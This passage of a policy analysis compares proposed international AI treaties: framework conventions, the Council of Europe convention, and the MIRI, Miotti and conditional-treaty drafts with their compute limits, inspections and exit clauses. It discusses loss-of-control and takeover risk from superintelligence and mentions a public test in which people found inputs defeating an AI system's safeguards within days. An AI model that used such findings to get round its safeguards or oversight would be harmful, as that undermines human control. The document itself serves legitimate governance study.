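Algorithmic discrimination, such as police use of a biased facial recognition system, mainly harms people inside the country where it happens, so other governments have little reason to punish it. A treaty against it has to work mostly through national courts and regulators, for instance by giving people a right to challenge the system's results. A state's duty to prevent discrimination also shouldn't lapse because another state ignores the same duty. Villalobos and Maas call treaties with such unconditional duties "law-making", and contrast them with "interdependent" treaties,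 under which one party's performance depends on the others'. They class framework conventions as law-making. Unconditional duties suit discrimination, but few governments would restrain their own AI laboratories regardless of what their rivals did.

Cyberattacks belong in more than one category. Governments have a common interest in catching criminals who use AI to break into banks, and they could agree to share evidence and report incidents. Many of these governments also hack one another and would not want inspectors looking into that.

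Who has to join also depends on the harm. Suppose ten states could build a dangerous system, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of one. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one state loses control is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^10 ≈ 18 per cent

Suppose a treaty cuts each member's risk to 0.2 per cent. The total risk falls to 2 per cent if all ten countries join, but only to 5.5 per cent if two stay out, and most of the remaining risk comes from those two. A treaty against discrimination with the same eight members would protect people in those eight countries, whatever the other two did.

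No single set of terms could fit all these problems. That rules out a convention with uniform duties and one enforcement system, but a treaty can contain several sets of terms or let parties add them later.

### Four possible structures

States could organise the rules in at least four ways.

| Structure | Scope | Speed | Depth | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One comprehensive convention | All the main AI issues, settled together | Slow | Potentially high, because states can trade concessions | Wide if every bloc gains, but one dispute can keep a state out of everything |
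| Framework convention with protocols | Wide, with details left for later | Often quick for the parent treaty, slow for protocols | Low at first | Wide for the parent treaty, usually narrower for protocols |
| Several narrow treaties | One issue each, with gaps between them | Quick where states already agree | Different for each treaty | Different for each treaty |
| Stronger sector bodies, no AI treaty | AI within fields such as aviation | Fairly quick, because the bodies exist | Can be high within a sector, but low outside it | Already almost universal in some sectors |

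The nearest precedent for a comprehensive convention is the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. States negotiated it from 1973 to 1982 as a package covering fishing, shipping and seabed mining, among other issues. Coastal states gained economic zones 200 nautical miles wide, and naval powers secured passage through straits. The convention entered into force in 1994, and the United States, which objected to its mining rules, has never joined. If an AI treaty also took 21 years from the start of negotiations to entry into force, it would regulate technology that did not exist when it was negotiated.

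The narrow treaties Dalton favours avoid this wait only where states already agree. On autonomous weapons, for example, a UN expert group is still discussing a binding text, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026).

Villalobos and Maas worry that separate treaties would also have separate memberships. They imagine the United States and its allies signing a treaty on model safety, with duties light enough to preserve their technical lead. China might then lead developing countries that felt excluded into a rival treaty that stressed shared benefits and strict controls on risk. The two treaties could conflict, and neither would do enough about the loss of control in the example above because neither would bind both leading AI powers.

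### Leaving AI to sector bodies

Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear model because AI has so many uses. They would rather strengthen the institutions that regulate particular sectors, and they take aviation and telecommunications as models.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, shows how demanding sector rules can be. Its governing council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a standard takes effect unless a majority of member states object. A state that can't meet a standard must tell the others, which may then refuse to recognise its aircraft or pilot certificates. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) combines binding rules on the use of radio frequencies with voluntary technical standards. Both organisations rest on treaties, so this option avoids a treaty on AI but still relies on binding law.

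ICAO could set the standards an AI system must meet before it flies an airliner, and health agencies could do the same for diagnostic software. This approach is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a laboratory can train one before anyone has chosen a use for it. A loss of control during training or testing would happen before any sector regulator had a reason to examine the model.

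Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, argues against a single global AI agency. He gives three examples of AI problems that call for different institutions: autonomous weapons fall under arms control, surveillance that threatens civil liberties under human rights, and the concentration of AI capability in a few countries, which hampers development elsewhere, under economic development. He doubts that one organisation could handle them all well. He adds that China, Russia and the United States at least agree that nuclear proliferation is harmful, whereas experts still dispute the long-term dangers of AI. Members of a global agency would therefore struggle even to agree on its priorities.

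Nabil proposes that existing UN agencies start their own AI programmes, with working groups to identify where the UN has an advantage. The ITU would do more on technical standards. Other agencies would offer voluntary frameworks and advice to developing countries that lack their own regulators. He expects the UN to have more success with civilian subjects than military ones, and thinks it could build expertise and credibility on civilian subjects first.

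This is sensible advice for much of AI policy, but it postpones dealing with the most dangerous and disputed uses. Nabil mainly objects to an agency "without a specific mandate". A convention could meet that objection if each protocol created a body with a defined task or assigned work to one. Nabil also accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions.

### The two-step process

Villalobos and Maas think a framework convention is probably the most workable option. It starts with a parent treaty, which usually sets the objectives of the whole system and lays down broad commitments, such as a duty to take "measures" or develop policies towards those objectives. These commitments are vague but binding. The treaty usually also creates a conference of the parties, where members meet regularly to review progress and negotiate, and a secretariat to handle administration. Protocols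 then add the specific duties.

The process makes a first agreement easier because a government can join without accepting every later rule. Joining also commits states to a common forum for future talks, which makes it harder for powerful members to pick different negotiating partners for each issue and assures weaker members of a seat.

Another advantage of protocols is that they let negotiators wait for better evidence, while the parent treaty sets a minimum that ambitious governments can exceed. Regulators often face the Collingridge dilemma: when a technology is new, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. A detailed AI treaty written too early might keep poor rules in place for decades, since multilateral treaties are difficult to amend.

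Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that some governments will treat the treaty's minimum requirements as all they need to do, and that others may ratify the parent treaty but refuse the protocols that give it substance. A convention could also create the illusion that states have dealt with AI, and crowd out better rules. They cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who sees the need for a framework as a sign of political stalemate. Negotiators who could not agree on specific duties the first time will probably struggle to agree on them later.

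Most protocols are also open only to members of the parent treaty. A government that wanted an AI safety protocol but rejected the convention's language on sharing benefits would have to accept both or neither. Drafters can avoid this by opening an agreement to countries outside the parent treaty. The United States, for example, joined a 1995 agreement on fish stocks that implements part of the Law of the Sea convention, although it has never joined the convention.

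### What happened with climate change

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change shows that states can join a general treaty quickly but take much longer to settle the details. States adopted the convention in 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, its first protocol with binding emission limits, took effect in 2005, eleven years after the convention, and the Paris Agreement took effect in 2016. Biodiversity law moved at a similar pace. Its framework convention took effect in 1993, and the protocols that Villalobos and Maas mention followed in 2003 and 2014.

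The ozone treaties show that the two-step process need not be this slow. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was also a framework, and the Montreal Protocol entered into force only about four months after it did. The process was faster because the problem and the politics were different, including the availability of substitutes for the banned chemicals.

Either timetable would be slow for AI. Kyoto's limits began to apply in 2008, sixteen years after states adopted the parent convention. The first ozone limits applied a little over four years after the Vienna Convention. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about a hundredfold over the ozone timetable. A framework on AI would therefore have to move faster than the ozone agreements did, or include rules on the most urgent risks in the parent treaty itself.

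Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* compares the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement as choices between strict commitments and wide participation. Under Kyoto, governments negotiated binding targets, which probably discouraged some large polluters from taking part. Under Paris, each government sets its own target. More than 190 parties have joined, but they are legally bound only to submit targets and strengthen them over time, not to meet them. Members rely on political pressure to get targets met, and a government that is missing its own may not want to criticise others.

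Targets that governments set for themselves could be useful for AI problems where every contribution helps, such as funding safety research or providing public access to computing power. They would be a poor way to prevent a loss of control over AI, because one government with a very weak target could endanger all the others.

### A hybrid with firm duties from the start

Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to address these weaknesses. The parent treaty would have a wide scope and set detailed duties wherever states already agree, leaving only the disputed issues to protocols. They point to the Basel Convention of 1989, which sets specific rules for moving hazardous waste across borders but left liability for damage to a later protocol. The example also shows the risk of deferring issues this way, because states adopted the liability protocol in 1999 and it had still not entered into force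 25 years later.

They propose several other changes to the usual design:

- Verification would begin at once, through an existing or new institution. If states refused a full system, the parent treaty would at least create a basic one that the conference of the parties could develop without a new protocol.
- The treaty would list protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates, while leaving room for subjects nobody had foreseen.
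- Members would gain economically from complying. The treaty could make access to markets, or to certain benefits of AI, depend on meeting its standards.

A treaty can require states to negotiate by a certain date, but it cannot make them agree. The NPT, for example, has required good-faith negotiations on disarmament since 1970. Economic rewards for compliance have better support. Trade and finance treaties performed best in Hoffman and colleagues' review, although rewarding compliance is not the same as having a trade treaty.

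The hybrid depends most on whether enough agreement already exists to write firm duties. As evidence that it does, Villalobos and Maas cite UN resolutions calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and a growing view that some systems should be off limits. But the resolutions are not binding, and governments can support safety in general without agreeing on what to forbid. One possible prohibition that Villalobos and Maas suggest would cover highly advanced systems capable of longer-range planning. Companies now market AI agents for their ability to plan and carry out long tasks, so a ban worded that way would be far more controversial than the resolutions were.

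### The CIGI and Singapore proposals

Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, worked out such a structure for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Their convention would aim to share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks and make legitimate decisions about its future. They sketch nine possible protocols. Three concern benefits, including access to AI tools and the distribution of income from AI. Four concern risks, namely threats to public safety, concentrated power, manipulation and military use. Of the other two, one covers decisions on AI that affect all humanity, and the other covers public deliberation about more distant questions, such as sentient AI. They concede that separate legal instruments might suit some of these subjects better.

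Safety would be an early priority. States would promise not to allow any system that posed an unacceptable risk to global public safety, to enforce common standards, and to cooperate with verification. Restrictions would depend on the assessed risk of each system:

1. Negligible risk: no coordinated international restrictions.
2. Manageable risk: developers and users need a licence, which national authorities could issue under common standards.
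3. Tolerable risk: only a joint international laboratory may develop or run the system.
4. Unacceptable risk: nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist.

Under the safety protocol, a council would make the main political decisions, a scientific commission would advise it, an agency would set standards and monitor compliance, and a dispute mechanism would settle disagreements. A core group could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply everywhere eventually. Their proposal gives the loss-of-control problem its own terms and institutions, in line with the argument about different harms.

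The tiers require states to decide how much risk they will tolerate. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power, where regulators typically require each plant's chance of severe core damage to be below one in 10,000 a year. Copying that number for AI would be unwise. If 50 AI systems each had that annual chance of causing a global catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe over ten years would be 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5 per cent. Experts also have far more experience of how reactors fail than of how advanced AI might.

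Singapore's proposal is less specific. In his speech of 26 September 2026, Balakrishnan asked states only to consider every option, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He named three risks: losing control of autonomous systems, misuse by rogue actors to make weapons of mass destruction, and wide economic, social and political disruption. He wanted testing before deployment, limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways for people to intervene. Garekar reports that he also thought it "too late to call for a halt", because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake. AI development would therefore continue under his convention, while the fourth CIGI tier could stop some of it.

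Balakrishnan suggested that a new institution might do for AI some of what the ITU and the IAEA do in their fields. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reports that he saw scientific cooperation as one starting point. Governments that disagree about regulation could still develop comparable tests, build a shared understanding of AI's risks and report serious incidents quickly across borders. He also wanted every state to have a meaningful role, not only those with the best models or the most money.

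These first steps are mostly coordination problems, so they are a practical place to begin. Balakrishnan compared the rules he wanted to traffic lights, which everyone understands the same way. The comparison works well for tests and incident reports but less well for the superpower race he described, because a state might gain a great deal by ignoring a limit that its rivals respect, while a driver gains little by running a red light into traffic.

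### The Council of Europe's convention

States have already negotiated one framework convention on AI, which the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024 and opened for signature that September. The convention requires parties to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its general principles include transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Parties must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and assess and reduce risks to those rights.

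The wording leaves governments much discretion. For instance, they must "seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but only "as appropriate for the context". Doughty Street Chambers' *The Artificial Intelligence Framework Convention* finds that the language mostly encourages and promotes, and that it contains few precisely defined rights. Villalobos and Maas consider most of the obligations redundant, because established international rules already impose them.

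The convention's exemptions exclude many of the harms described at the start of this section. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security, though these must still respect other international law. It does not cover national defence at all. Research on systems not yet in use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As a result, the convention does little about AI weapons or dangerous systems still in the laboratory. Despite its broad title, it mainly addresses the human rights part of the problem.

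The convention covers private companies only in part. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, a government may apply the same principles or take different measures that fit the convention's purpose. Norway has declared that it will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) considers the flexible principles a strength but expects the exemptions, including those for most private-sector activity, to limit the convention's effect.

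On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register listed 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. They include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel, Switzerland and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, in June 2026. The Council of Europe says that all G7 members have signed, but the register does not list France, Germany or Italy individually, so the Council seems to be counting the EU's signature for them.

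The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months. Only the EU, which is not a member state, has ratified, on 15 May 2026. Even if four more signatories, including at least three member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would not bind anyone until 1 April 2027.

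The EU's ratification is also weak evidence that the convention can change behaviour. The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through its AI Act, which it had already adopted in 2024. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). It has the form of a binding treaty, but so far governments have mainly used it to show support for AI rules based on human rights.

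Vague duties alone evidently do not make ratification fast, although supporters of framework conventions expect them to attract members quickly. The climate convention gained the 50 ratifications it needed in about a year and a half, but the AI convention gained one in more than two years, even though it requires little and exempts the most sensitive uses. The hybrid that Villalobos and Maas recommend would require considerably more of governments.

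## What do the proposed AI treaties say, and how much do they borrow from nonproliferation?

Researchers have drafted treaties that would require far more of governments than the Council of Europe's convention, which requires little. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft has fifteen articles, and they name similar earlier laws or practices for all but the one on definitions. They caution that a precedent shows only that states can adopt such a clause, not that it will work for AI.

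### The MIRI draft and its precedents

Several of the precedents are treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. START, signed in 1991, cut long-range nuclear weapons. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. Another precedent, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, capped the warships of five naval powers.

| Article | Main content | Main precedents the drafters cite |
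|---|---|---|
| I. Purpose | No superintelligence, and no work that materially advances towards it | NPT; 1995 protocol on blinding lasers |
| II. Definitions | Superintelligence, compute limits, chip clusters | None |
| III. Institutions | A council of the United States and China above a technical body | IAEA Board of Governors; INF Treaty; START |
| IV. Training | A ban above 10^24 FLOP and approval above 10^22 | Threshold Test Ban Treaty; Washington Naval Treaty; START |
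| V. Chip consolidation | Larger clusters go into declared sites | Washington Naval Treaty; START; Chemical Weapons Convention; IAEA safeguards |
| VI. Chip production | Tracking from the factory, and no sales to outsiders | INF Treaty; NPT; Chemical Weapons Convention; Nuclear Suppliers Group |
| VII. Chip use | Continuous checks at declared sites | IAEA safeguards; INF Treaty; START |
| VIII. Research limits | No research towards superintelligence or around the limits | American secrecy and export laws; voluntary limits on genetic research |
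| IX. Checks on research | Interviews, job monitoring, embedded auditors | IAEA Additional Protocol; a centre that employed former Soviet weapons scientists |
| X. Detection | Intelligence, short-notice inspections, whistleblowers | ABM Treaty; Chemical Weapons Convention; Refugee Convention |
| XI. Disputes | Answers within days, then a council ruling | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII. Protective actions | Sabotage or force as a last resort | UN Charter; action against Iraq and Iran |
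| XIII. Model reviews | Tests that inform changes to the limits | START |
| XIV. Revision | Amendment by the council, and a review every three years | NPT; Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions; Outer Space Treaty |
| XV. Duration and exit | No expiry, and twelve months' notice to leave | Chemical Weapons Convention; Outer Space Treaty |

The drafters modelled the MIRI agreement's preamble on the NPT's, but its Article I goes further than the NPT's, which only forbids nuclear-weapon states to spread their weapons. Members of the MIRI agreement would have to help, or at least not obstruct, efforts to stop non-members from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want this stronger commitment because they think a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. They cite the protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for banning a technology early, though that protocol covers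 use and transfer but not development.

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability. Article II therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to prove that a developer exceeded a numerical limit. The draft relies heavily on this presumption but cites no precedent for it.

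### Limits on training, chips and research

Scher and colleagues estimated that by mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than the limit of 10^24 FLOP. One of the models above the limit is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. People have already downloaded many of these models, so the draft does not ban their use, but it caps further training of them at 10^23 FLOP.

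The 1974 test ban treaty limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. The naval treaty and START set limits below what the parties already had, so they had to scrap ships and warheads. These treaties are good precedents for states accepting numerical limits, even painful ones. But kilotons and tonnes measured a weapon's power fairly directly, while compute is only a proxy for what an AI system can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before training.

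Within 120 days, members would have to place every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would notice the rule. Large data centres could stay where they are, in private hands. Scher and colleagues chose the number by asking how long a hidden cluster of that size would need to break the training limit. With fast, low-precision arithmetic and half the chips' capacity in use, each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second:

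10^24 FLOP ÷ (16 chips × 10^15 FLOP a second) ≈ 2 years

The same cluster would pass the lower limit of 10^22 in about a week. If a developer could link ten hidden clusters over the internet without losing speed, the two years would shrink to about ten weeks. Article VIII therefore forbids research into decentralised training.

It also forbids research into better ways to train general-purpose systems and into faster chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, although research on specific applications such as drug discovery would remain legal. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative while better algorithms keep making any compute limit less effective. They worry especially about sudden jumps in efficiency. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed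 for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress.

None of the precedents for this article is a treaty. The closest is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. The Act's constitutionality is unsettled because in 1979 the government dropped the main test case, a suit to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works. The NPT, by contrast, recognises a right to nuclear research for peaceful purposes.

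Enforcing the research ban would require monitoring researchers as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and believe that only hundreds of people are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and be stationed in high-risk organisations. These measures might work for large projects, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to find.

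### Who decides

The same bans would apply to every member, but the Executive Council running the agreement would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would normally need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, so a Brazilian university planning such a run could need consent from both governments.

Scher and colleagues say that the MIRI council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the IAEA's board is far larger and can decide by majority vote. The council would also have unusual control over amendments. It could amend the whole agreement for every member by its own consensus, whereas an amendment to the NPT binds only the states that ratify it. Other members could make recommendations, which the council could ignore.

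The compute limits don't depend on this arrangement. The version on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same limits but a council of fifteen, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. The council decides mostly by majority, under a conference in which every member has one vote. If the treaty's agency doesn't answer a training request within 30 days, the request counts as approved. The two-country version could act faster when the United States and China agree, but it gives other countries much less reason to feel bound by the result.

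Taiwan needs separate treatment under either version because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China does not accept it as a state. Nuclear practice offers a useful model, since Taiwan is outside the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States.

### Inspections, force and exit

The draft borrows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. But each inspection would need the agreement of the whole council, and the text doesn't require a council member to recuse itself when the site is its own, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive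 Council vote to stop it. Even so, no state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this with other sources of information. The two powers would use their own satellites and spies, and members could not interfere with these or deliberately hide sites from them, a rule taken from the ABM Treaty. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, which the drafters added because nuclear safeguards don't protect informants from their own governments. This is one of the draft's better inventions, since a secret AI project would need skilled staff, and some of them might share the fear of superintelligence.

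Article XII covers what happens if detection and sanctions fail. A member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker would have to explain it publicly and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to treat the action as aggression.

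Most of the precedents here are actions states took, such as the 2010 cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 bombing of its nuclear sites, rather than rules they agreed to. The main legal text the drafters cite is the UN Charter, which lets the Security Council authorise force and lets states defend themselves against armed attack. It is disputed whether a state may strike before any attack has happened, and building a data centre is not obviously an attack. Members could waive their right to object, but a treaty cannot take that right from a country that never joined, and the Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. The article could still deter cheating, but it would not make it lawful to strike a country outside the treaty.

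The withdrawal clause repeats the NPT's "extraordinary events" wording but adds a condition. During the twelve months' notice, the departing state would have to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This is meant to prevent a repeat of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT, when it kept its reactor and plutonium. Scher and colleagues find no close precedent for the condition. A departing government might well refuse to comply, so they also mention switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips, though the draft does not include them.

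### Two simpler proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an earlier and much shorter draft. It also sets its main limit at 10^24 FLOP, but it bans possessing and using systems above that limit as well as developing them. Its members would therefore have to withdraw all 50 to 100 models that the MIRI draft allows, including any that people have already downloaded. Developers of systems above 10^21 FLOP would have to follow safety rules such as outside audits.

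Miotti names the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as models. One article repeats the NPT's promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race, with "artificial intelligence" in place of "nuclear". Members would also negotiate in good faith to create an inspection agency, and would report their own hardware until it existed. Leaving the agency to later negotiation is a serious weakness, because the treaty would take effect 60 days after any two states ratified it. The ban could therefore be in force with no inspectors and no major AI power. The more original clauses require members to test emergency plans for stopping a training run and to meet every year to review the limit.

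*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) centres on a proposed "Conditional AI Safety Treaty". The paper lists the treaty's provisions but does not draft a full legal text. Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models in countries such as Britain and Japan, would set a compute threshold and examine every model above it. Development could continue unless the institutes found the risk unacceptable, in which case states would have to ensure that it paused. The paper gives no figure for the threshold. The proposals it reviews would start regulating models at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range.

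The condition is inconsistent about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But the pause applies when the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. With current tests, they might be unable to reach either conclusion about many models, since Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The provisions also don't settle what happens if an American institute clears an American model and a Chinese one objects.

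This proposal borrows least from nonproliferation. Its safety audits resemble the regulation of nuclear power plants, and its rule that cloud companies must identify their customers comes from banking.

| | MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Compute cap (Miotti) | Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Superintelligence, training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Human-level AI, superintelligence, and any system above 10^24 FLOP | Nothing outright; a model's development pauses if its risk is unacceptable |
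| Who is bound | Members, led by the United States and China; outsiders face chip embargoes and possible force | States that ratify, once two have done so | Members, which would need to include the United States and China |
| Are states treated unequally? | Same bans, but two states hold vetoes | No | Not formally, but states with institutes do the judging |
| How compliance is checked | Chip registers, resident inspectors, intelligence, interviews, whistleblowers | Self-reporting at first; an agency to follow | Audits, reports from cloud companies, chip tracking, inspections |
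| What members gain | Supervised use of AI chips and trade in them | A promise to work on sharing the benefits of safe AI | No listed benefit beyond lower risk |
| How it ends | No expiry; leavers give twelve months' notice and give up their chips | An agency may lift the cap; leavers give six months' notice | No end or exit clause |

### Why a limit needs an aim and an end

The MIRI commentary describes conditions for lifting the restrictions, including years of success in alignment research (the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend). The articles themselves set no such conditions. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), presented at a workshop in July 2026, addresses this gap.

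Governments that limit AI give up some of its benefits, so they will want to know what would allow them to lift the limits. They may also sign for different reasons, such as fear of losing control, engineered pandemics or mass unemployment, and they cannot agree on whether a treaty has achieved its aim unless they first agree on what the aim is. A compute limit makes this more pressing because it is only a proxy, and it could keep blocking useful systems after researchers had learned to build them safely.

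Finke reviewed the main treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone, and found none with specific criteria for deciding that the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly cover early withdrawal by a state. Finke therefore distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which raises the limit, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. Finke judges possible conditions by whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states, and whether they have worked before.

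No candidate does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. An absence of accidents is better evidence, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident. Progress in safety research tracks the risk most closely, but it is hard to measure. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system without finding an input that defeated its safeguards in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days.

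Finke considers START perhaps the closest precedent for an AI limit. It had a term of 15 years, which the parties could extend by five. New START, its successor, had a term of ten years and allowed an extension of up to five. The NPT, by contrast, has had no end date since 1995. Finke's recommendation is closer to START, but with a much shorter term:

1. Restrictions apply from the start and last five years.
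2. Meanwhile, a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing them, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption.
3. If members cannot agree on those conditions in time, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

The idea of settling the conditions later comes from the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, but that treaty imposed no binding cuts while the science developed. Finke's order, with binding limits first, is better for AI because the technology could change a great deal while the conditions are being settled.

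START's record is less encouraging than its design. The 1991 treaty expired in December 2009, more than a year before New START took effect, and mutual inspections stopped in between. New START then expired in 2026 with nothing to replace it. If members needed unanimity to extend an AI agreement, a government that wanted to resume the race could wait for the deadline. Finke suggests that a smaller group of members could make the final decision. Finke also warns that developers who expected the limit to lapse would prepare for it. They could stockpile chips and start large training runs on the day it ended.

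Finke's exit clause also conflicts with MIRI's. Finke recommends four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months so that others can make sure the departing state cannot race. A treaty that left capable countries outside would have trouble protecting members from outsiders while also protecting everyone else from a member that leaves.

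### What comes from nonproliferation

The drafts borrow many of their mechanisms from the nuclear regime, including declared sites, inspectors, export controls and regular reviews. They leave out the NPT's central bargain. None of them lets some states keep the dangerous technology while others renounce it, so none needs a promise that those states will eventually disarm. Miotti still includes a version of that promise, as a duty on all members to prevent an arms race.

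The MIRI draft looks like an arms control deal between two rivals, with nonproliferation rules for everyone else. The United States and China would give up the most, since they lead in frontier AI, and would supervise each other much as Washington and Moscow did under START. Other countries would get supervised access to chips if they joined and face an embargo if they did not. The draft treats countries more equally than the NPT does in deciding who may have the technology, but less equally in deciding who makes the rules.

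The drafters' new provisions mostly reflect how AI differs from nuclear weapons. They needed limits that officials can change quickly, so MIRI's technical body could alter a threshold immediately for up to 30 days in an emergency. They also needed checks on what chips do as well as where they are. The research ban is the largest departure from nuclear treaties, because those could rely on controlling scarce material even after the basic science was public. A government willing to accept chip inspections might still refuse to police what its scientists study and publish.

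### Writing a treaty before governments want one

These drafts assume a political will that does not yet exist. A government would have to believe that superintelligence is a mortal danger before it would let a rival's inspectors into its data centres and accept strikes on its hardware if it cheated. Once governments believed that, writing the treaty might be easy by comparison. Scher and colleagues concede that the will is missing, but argue that leaders may come to understand the danger suddenly and will then need measures they can negotiate and adopt quickly.

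The history of nuclear testing partly supports them. Britain and the United States proposed a partial test ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban Missile Crisis. In July 1963, after the crisis, negotiators in Moscow finished a similar treaty in less than two weeks. They had also worked on a complete ban, but the treaty they adopted left out underground tests, which were hard to detect. A crisis may therefore favour whichever prepared text requires the least inspection, and the full MIRI agreement requires more than any other proposal.

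Scher and colleagues partly allow for this by outlining a path in stages, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration. It would include a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Governments could take this step without accepting the case for a halt.

A treaty drafted in advance can also go out of date. Scher and colleagues' draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence merely by running. Negotiators would now have to recheck that judgement. If models can do substantial AI research themselves, inspectors would also have to monitor how people use them, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder and perhaps impossible.

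## Which states resist binding rules on AI, and why?

In autumn 2026, governments discussed AI at the UN General Assembly and Security Council, at a weapons conference in Geneva, and in meetings between the United States and China. None of these talks produced a binding limit on AI. But the states that rejected binding limits differed from forum to forum, and some of them want other kinds of rules.

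### The September call for control

A government could sign the statement that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September without favouring a treaty. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the text of that statement, asks for less than the "binding safety measures" reported in Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. It calls on companies to adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, but doesn't specify which authority would make the tests mandatory. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain levels of capability.

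Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed by the launch, including two from Finland. The signatories included leaders from Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Turkey, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, but none from the United States, China or India.

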